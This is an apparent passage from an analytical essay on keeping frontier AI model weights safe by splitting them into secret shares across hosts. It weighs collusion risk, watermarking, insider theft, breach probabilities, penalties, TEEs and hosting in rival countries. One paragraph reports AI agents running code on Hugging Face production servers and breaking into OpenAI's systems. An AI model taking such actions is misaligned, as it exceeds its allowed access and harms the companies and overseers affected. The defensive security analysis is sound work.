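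Colluding hosts may be able to use the model without reconstructing its weights. Two servers that together hold a complete set of shares can run their own queries through the normal inference protocol. No share leaves either server, and the computation looks like ordinary service. The owner can prevent this by acting as the dealer, but that is expensive.

### Would a mark in the weights identify the group?

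An owner could try to trace stolen copies of a model by changing some of its weights in a pattern, with changes too small to affect the model's answers. But if all the hosts' shares lead to one model, this wouldn't reveal which hosts pooled their shares, because every group that reconstructs the model gets the same pattern.

Inference would fail if the owner gave the hosts slightly inconsistent shares so that each pair would reconstruct a different version of the weights. In the three-server arrangement that PUMA uses, each server holds two of the three pieces of every weight. Suppose the modulus is 101, a weight of 6 is split into 50, 20 and 37, and an input of 7 is split into 20, 60 and 28. The owner marks server 3's copy by changing its first piece of the weight from 50 to 51.

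Servers 1 and 2 would still reconstruct a weight of 6, while servers 2 and 3 would get 7, so the mark would distinguish these pairs. (Servers 1 and 3 would notice that their copies differ.) But during inference, server 3 multiplies its copy of that piece by 28, the third piece of the input, so the extra 1 changes the result from 42 to 70. The pieces of the input are random, so even the smallest inconsistency in a weight adds a random number to the answer. Only a change that is the same for all the servers is harmless, and such a change can't be used to tell them apart.

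The owner can mark whole groups of servers instead. If it runs the model at five sites and gives each site its own marked version, the mark in a stolen copy identifies the site it came from. If that site has two servers and both shares are needed to recover the weights, the mark implicates both servers. If it has three servers and any two shares are enough, there are three possible pairs.

Even then, the evidence is weaker than a traceable share would provide. An intruder could have broken into both servers, or the owner, who knows every mark, could have leaked the copy. Thieves with copies from two sites can also compare them, find the weights that differ and mix the two versions. Fingerprinting codes, which Goyal and colleagues mention as a tool for tracing pirated keys, set the patterns of marks so that a mixture still identifies some of its sources. These codes rely on limits on how thieves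 combine their copies, but someone who has the weights can change any of them, for example by training the model further.

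## Would separate servers really keep a frontier model's weights apart?

An owner that can't reliably catch hosts pooling their shares has to judge beforehand whether they are likely to do it. Earlier multiparty systems provide limited evidence, because they protected data such as farmers' bids and browser statistics, which few people would have paid much for. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could be worth billions to a competitor.

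### Where frontier weights run today

AI companies seem to give each host, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, a whole model rather than a share of its weights, so a thief needs to get into only one of the places where the model runs.

The published security advice, from RAND and from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, relies on TEEs. The two sources aren't independent, because the chief executive of Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, co-wrote RAND's report.

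Evaluators have used TEEs too. AVERI, an evaluation institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside GPU TEEs on Google's cloud, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Neither institute could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the test questions. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the test didn't hide the weights from an outside host.

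Researchers have proposed multiparty alternatives. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024), for example, describes a decentralised system that is meant to hide both the model and the user's input as long as one node is honest. There appears to be no public evidence that any AI company splits a frontier model's weights among separately run servers, but companies publish little about how they store weights, so one could be doing it without disclosing it.

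### Why the hosts might keep their shares separate

The best argument for secret sharing is that a thief who breaches only one server learns nothing about the weights. Unlike an encrypted file, a single share made from truly random numbers can't be used to recover the weights, however much computing power the thief has.

Rival companies also have commercial reasons not to collude. *MORSE* (2024), which describes a protocol for two servers from different cloud companies, argues that a company offering its share to the other would give a competitor evidence of a leak, which the competitor could use to take legal action and win over the first company's customers. *MORSE* is concerned with data-privacy law. An owner of weights would probably rely on trade-secret law instead, but the argument is otherwise the same. The deterrent is strongest before either company has approached the other, when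 neither knows how the other will respond.

Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, add that the damage to a large cloud company's reputation would likely outweigh the value of the stolen data. They are writing about data from organisations such as banks and hospitals, and they give no figures.

Contracts and audits can make individual hosts more trustworthy. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff can't get into customers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that Amazon's service terms include this guarantee and that a third party has verified the design. A model's owner could ask every host for the same guarantee and verification. An audit can check how a company has set up its machines, but it can't rule out a private arrangement between employees of two companies.

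An owner can also choose hosts with different hardware, software and staff, preferably in different countries. An attack that works on one server may then fail on another.

### Why they might not

The commercial argument is about companies, but their employees can steal too. An employee who sells a share of the weights keeps the money, while the employer suffers most of the reputational damage. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). He took the documents between May 2022 and April 2023 (ITPro, *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*), and was convicted almost three years after the last theft.

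Secret sharing would make this kind of theft harder, because an insider at one host would need a partner at another. But insiders don't always need access to the servers. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge is unproven, and OpenAI says it has found no sign that he improperly accessed or transferred weights, according to PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026).

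Neither case involves a confirmed theft of weights. That is only slightly reassuring, since a company might not notice such a theft and might not announce it if it did. Collusion between hosts would be especially hard to notice because their servers would keep giving users the right answers.

The owner would also have few hosts to choose from. For a trillion weights, each server needs about 100 H100s just to store its shares, and many more to serve the public. The companies that can easily provide this are mostly large clouds, and some of them develop their own models. Google, for example, hosts models from companies it competes with through Gemini. Two such hosts may compete to sell computing power, but both would benefit from seeing a third company's weights.

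The servers also have to be close together, or users will wait too long for answers. *A Disguise-and-Squeeze PIR Scheme for the MDS-TPIR Setting and Beyond* (2026), a paper on retrieving files privately from several servers, treats neighbouring servers as more likely to collude. This is an assumption for a mathematical example, but it seems reasonable. Liu and colleagues point out that if both servers are in the same cloud data centre, one malicious employee could read the memory of both.

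Liu and colleagues suggest putting small data centres in separate buildings on the same city block, each with its own staff and guards. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, and a signal crosses 200 metres of fibre in about a microsecond. This would solve the delay problem without giving one company access to both servers. However, they know of no large cloud company that has built such a pair, and both buildings would normally be under the same government.

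Hosts that look separate may still have a common weak point. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who rents machines from several clouds but administers them all. Anyone who steals the developer's credentials can get every share. The developer can avoid this by letting other organisations run the machines, but then has to persuade them to take part and coordinate with them. Meta, for example, reported that it initially took months to add each new advertiser to a system that computes jointly on Meta's and the advertiser's data.

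An intruder can break into several hosts without anyone's consent. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the same AI agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into OpenAI's own systems. Governments may not need consent either, because they can order companies on their territory to hand over their shares of the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American, so an owner that used these three clouds would depend heavily on one government.

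### How much safer are three servers than one?

Suppose any two of three servers can recover the weights, and each server has a 5% chance of a breach per year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least two in the same year is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance per year that an attacker exploits a flaw common to all three servers. The total rises to

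1 − (1 − 0.00725) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.7%

The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Independent breaches only | With a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, each with the whole model | 14% | 15% |
| One server with the whole model | 5% | 6% |
| Three servers, any two shares are enough | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Two servers, both shares needed | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Three servers, all three shares needed | 0.01% | 1.0% |

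An owner that now runs complete copies at three clouds would therefore gain a lot by splitting the weights into shares, even with a flaw common to all the servers. But requiring more shares to reconstruct the weights soon stops helping, because an attacker who exploits that flaw gets all the shares at once.

These percentages are only illustrations. If each server's risk is 10% instead of 5%, the first result rises from 0.7% to 2.8%, and if it is 2%, the result falls to 0.1%. The chance of a shared flaw adds to the total almost in full, so a 5% chance would raise the total from 1.7% to 5.7%. The calculation also assumes the servers refresh their shares every year.

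The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, nobody capable attacks the servers, and in the tenth a very capable attacker tries all three, with a 50% chance of success at each. Each server still has an average 5% chance of a breach per year. But in the tenth year the attacker has a 50% chance of getting at least two shares, so the overall risk is 5% per year, the same as if one server held the whole model. A frontier model's owner should worry about this case, since an attacker who wants the weights has little reason to stop at one server.

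### How large a penalty would deter two hosts?

Suppose two hosts could make $1 billion from the stolen weights and would split it evenly, with a 10% chance that someone catches them. A host that cares only about money will refuse if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

0.1 × penalty > $500 million

Each host would therefore have to lose more than $5 billion if caught. If it also had to give up its $500 million, a penalty above $4.5 billion would be enough. The penalty includes fines, damages and lost customers.

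The table shows how much the result depends on the value of the weights and the chance of detection.

| Value of the weights to both hosts together | 1% chance of detection | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 billion each | $500 million each | $100 million each |
| $1 billion | $50 billion each | $5 billion each | $1 billion each |
| $10 billion | $500 billion each | $50 billion each | $10 billion each |

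The owner can at least estimate how much the weights would be worth to a thief. They may be worth less than the training cost suggests, because a thief can't openly sell a stolen model and can copy some of its abilities through distillation instead. A host that can also use distillation may not consider the weights worth the risk of collusion.

The chance of detection is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many secret agreements go unnoticed. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) proposes fines for a different case, in which a client gives two clouds the same task and can notice if their answers differ. Hosts that steal weights can leave every answer unchanged, so comparing answers wouldn't reveal the theft.

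In the same paper, the client encourages informers by promising not to penalize one cloud that joins the collusion and then reports it. Because the informer goes along with the plan, it also avoids any penalty the colluders agreed on for betrayal. An owner could offer its hosts similar immunity, which would make each host trust the other less, but an informer would have to come forward before the weights reached a buyer.

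A large cloud company could plausibly lose $5 billion in business after such a scandal. A small host would go bankrupt well before losing that much, so raising its penalty above what it owns would have no effect. Penalties on the company also do little to deter an employee who acts alone, who is more likely to fear prison. In Ding's case, ITPro reports a maximum sentence of 10 years for each count of trade-secret theft.

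### Designs that depend less on the hosts

*Silent Guardians* (2026) says that two-server protocols inherently assume the servers won't collude, and lists measures that reduce the risk of collusion but don't remove it. An owner of weights has three main options, and the protection each gives depends on the attacker.

| Design | Criminals breaking in | Insiders at the hosts | States |
|---|---|---|---|
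| The owner runs one server, and its share is essential | They must also break into the owner | They can't recover the weights without the owner's share | A foreign state must also hack the owner; the owner's own government can compel it |
| Each share is in a different maker's TEE | They need a way into each TEE | Administrators are mostly shut out, but staff who can open the server may not be | A state can order hosts to attack their own machines |
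| The hosts are in rival countries | Little change | Collusion is harder to arrange | One state can't compel every host, but can still hack them |

### Keeping one share with the owner

If the owner runs one of two servers and both shares are needed to recover the weights, the other host can't recover them alone or with outside help. Running one server doesn't give the owner this protection when any two of three shares are enough, because the two outside hosts can combine their shares. The owner therefore has to choose a protocol that requires its share.

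The framework by Dauterman and colleagues lets the developer run one server itself, without a trusted execution environment (TEE). That takes hardly any computing when the secret is short, as in their example of splitting a backup key. For a language model, the developer would have to do about as much computing as the host.

The owner would need more hardware than if it ran the model alone, because 64-bit shares take up four times as much memory as 16-bit weights. An owner that rents machines because it has too few of its own therefore can't use this design, and an owner that has enough could run the model itself without giving a host anything.

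The design might still suit an owner that wants to limit its own staff's access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that for the most dangerous models, an owner may want to deny itself access to the weights from the first stage of training. If no complete copy existed outside protected hardware, an insider at the owner would need the host's share as well as the owner's. But if the owner keeps a readable copy, that copy is probably the easier target.

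### Putting each share in a different maker's TEE

Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has built a system like this for users' backup keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it splits each key among Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's cloud and Nitro on Amazon's cloud. Recovering the key requires all three shares, so it stays secret as long as at least one cloud and its TEE remain uncompromised.

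Signal considered using separate organisations but found that reliable ones were difficult and expensive to find, so it rents all three sets of machines itself. It uses TEEs partly to protect the keys from its own staff, who can start machines and change the software on them. An owner of weights could likewise use TEEs to limit the damage if someone stole its cloud credentials.

Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to exploit flaws in all three TEEs within the time it takes to notice a flaw and replace the affected machines. A year later, the TEE.fail attack made this less certain. It extracted keys from AMD's SEV-SNP as well as Intel's TEEs, according to The Hacker News (2025), so one method worked on two of the three types that Signal uses.

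TEEs add less protection against collusion between hosts than against hackers. A criminal group would find it very hard to get at the servers in both Microsoft's and Google's data centres, but two dishonest hosts would already have access to their own. TEEs still prevent an administrator from simply copying a share from memory. Someone may have to open a server instead, which other staff might notice.

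In the earlier calculation, choosing different makers lowers the total risk more than choosing a stronger TEE. A stronger TEE that cuts each server's own risk from 5% to 1% lowers the total from 1.7% to 1.0%. Using different makers to cut the risk of a shared flaw from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total from 1.7% to 0.8%.

An owner may not be able to get this benefit for a large model. It can use Intel processors at one host and AMD processors at another, but if both hosts use NVIDIA GPUs, a flaw in those GPUs would expose both shares. Dauterman and colleagues warn that few companies make secure hardware even for ordinary computing. They also say that their framework doesn't protect against bugs in the program itself. To protect against those, an owner would need different inference software at each host, and the versions would have to work together exactly.

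Signal's task is also easier. Recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds, users rarely need to do it, and the servers cost $0.0025 per user per year. A model's owner could split the key that decrypts its weights in the same way, but once a TEE had the key, it would hold the whole model. To keep the weights split during inference, the TEEs would have to exchange messages for every token, with the same speed and storage problems as any other secret-sharing system.

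Liu and colleagues suggest tamper-proof cages as another defence against physical attacks. If someone opened the cage, a sensor would make the server erase its memory or cut its own power. They leave the design to future work and mention hiring guards to watch the server as an alternative.

### Using hosts in rival countries

Using hosts in rival countries best protects the weights from a government that orders companies to cooperate. It doesn't help an American company that fears its own government, because that government could demand the weights from the company itself. It is more useful against a foreign government that has power over one host but not over the others or the owner.

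The distance would make chat very slow. Liu and colleagues mention that putting the data centres on either side of a shared border could avoid this. It's hard to think of a border where two governments distrust each other enough to refuse any cooperation, yet would both allow a fast private cable between their data centres.

A hostile government also starts with its own host's share. If any two of three shares are enough to reconstruct the weights, and each of the other two servers has a 5% risk of being compromised per year, the government has almost a 10% chance per year of getting the weights. That is about twice the risk of keeping the whole model on one server in a trusted country.

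An owner that puts the servers in rival countries should therefore require all three shares. A government that already has one share must then break into both of the other servers, which lowers its chance of success to 0.25% if the breaches are independent. But any of the three governments could stop the service by ordering its host to switch off the server.
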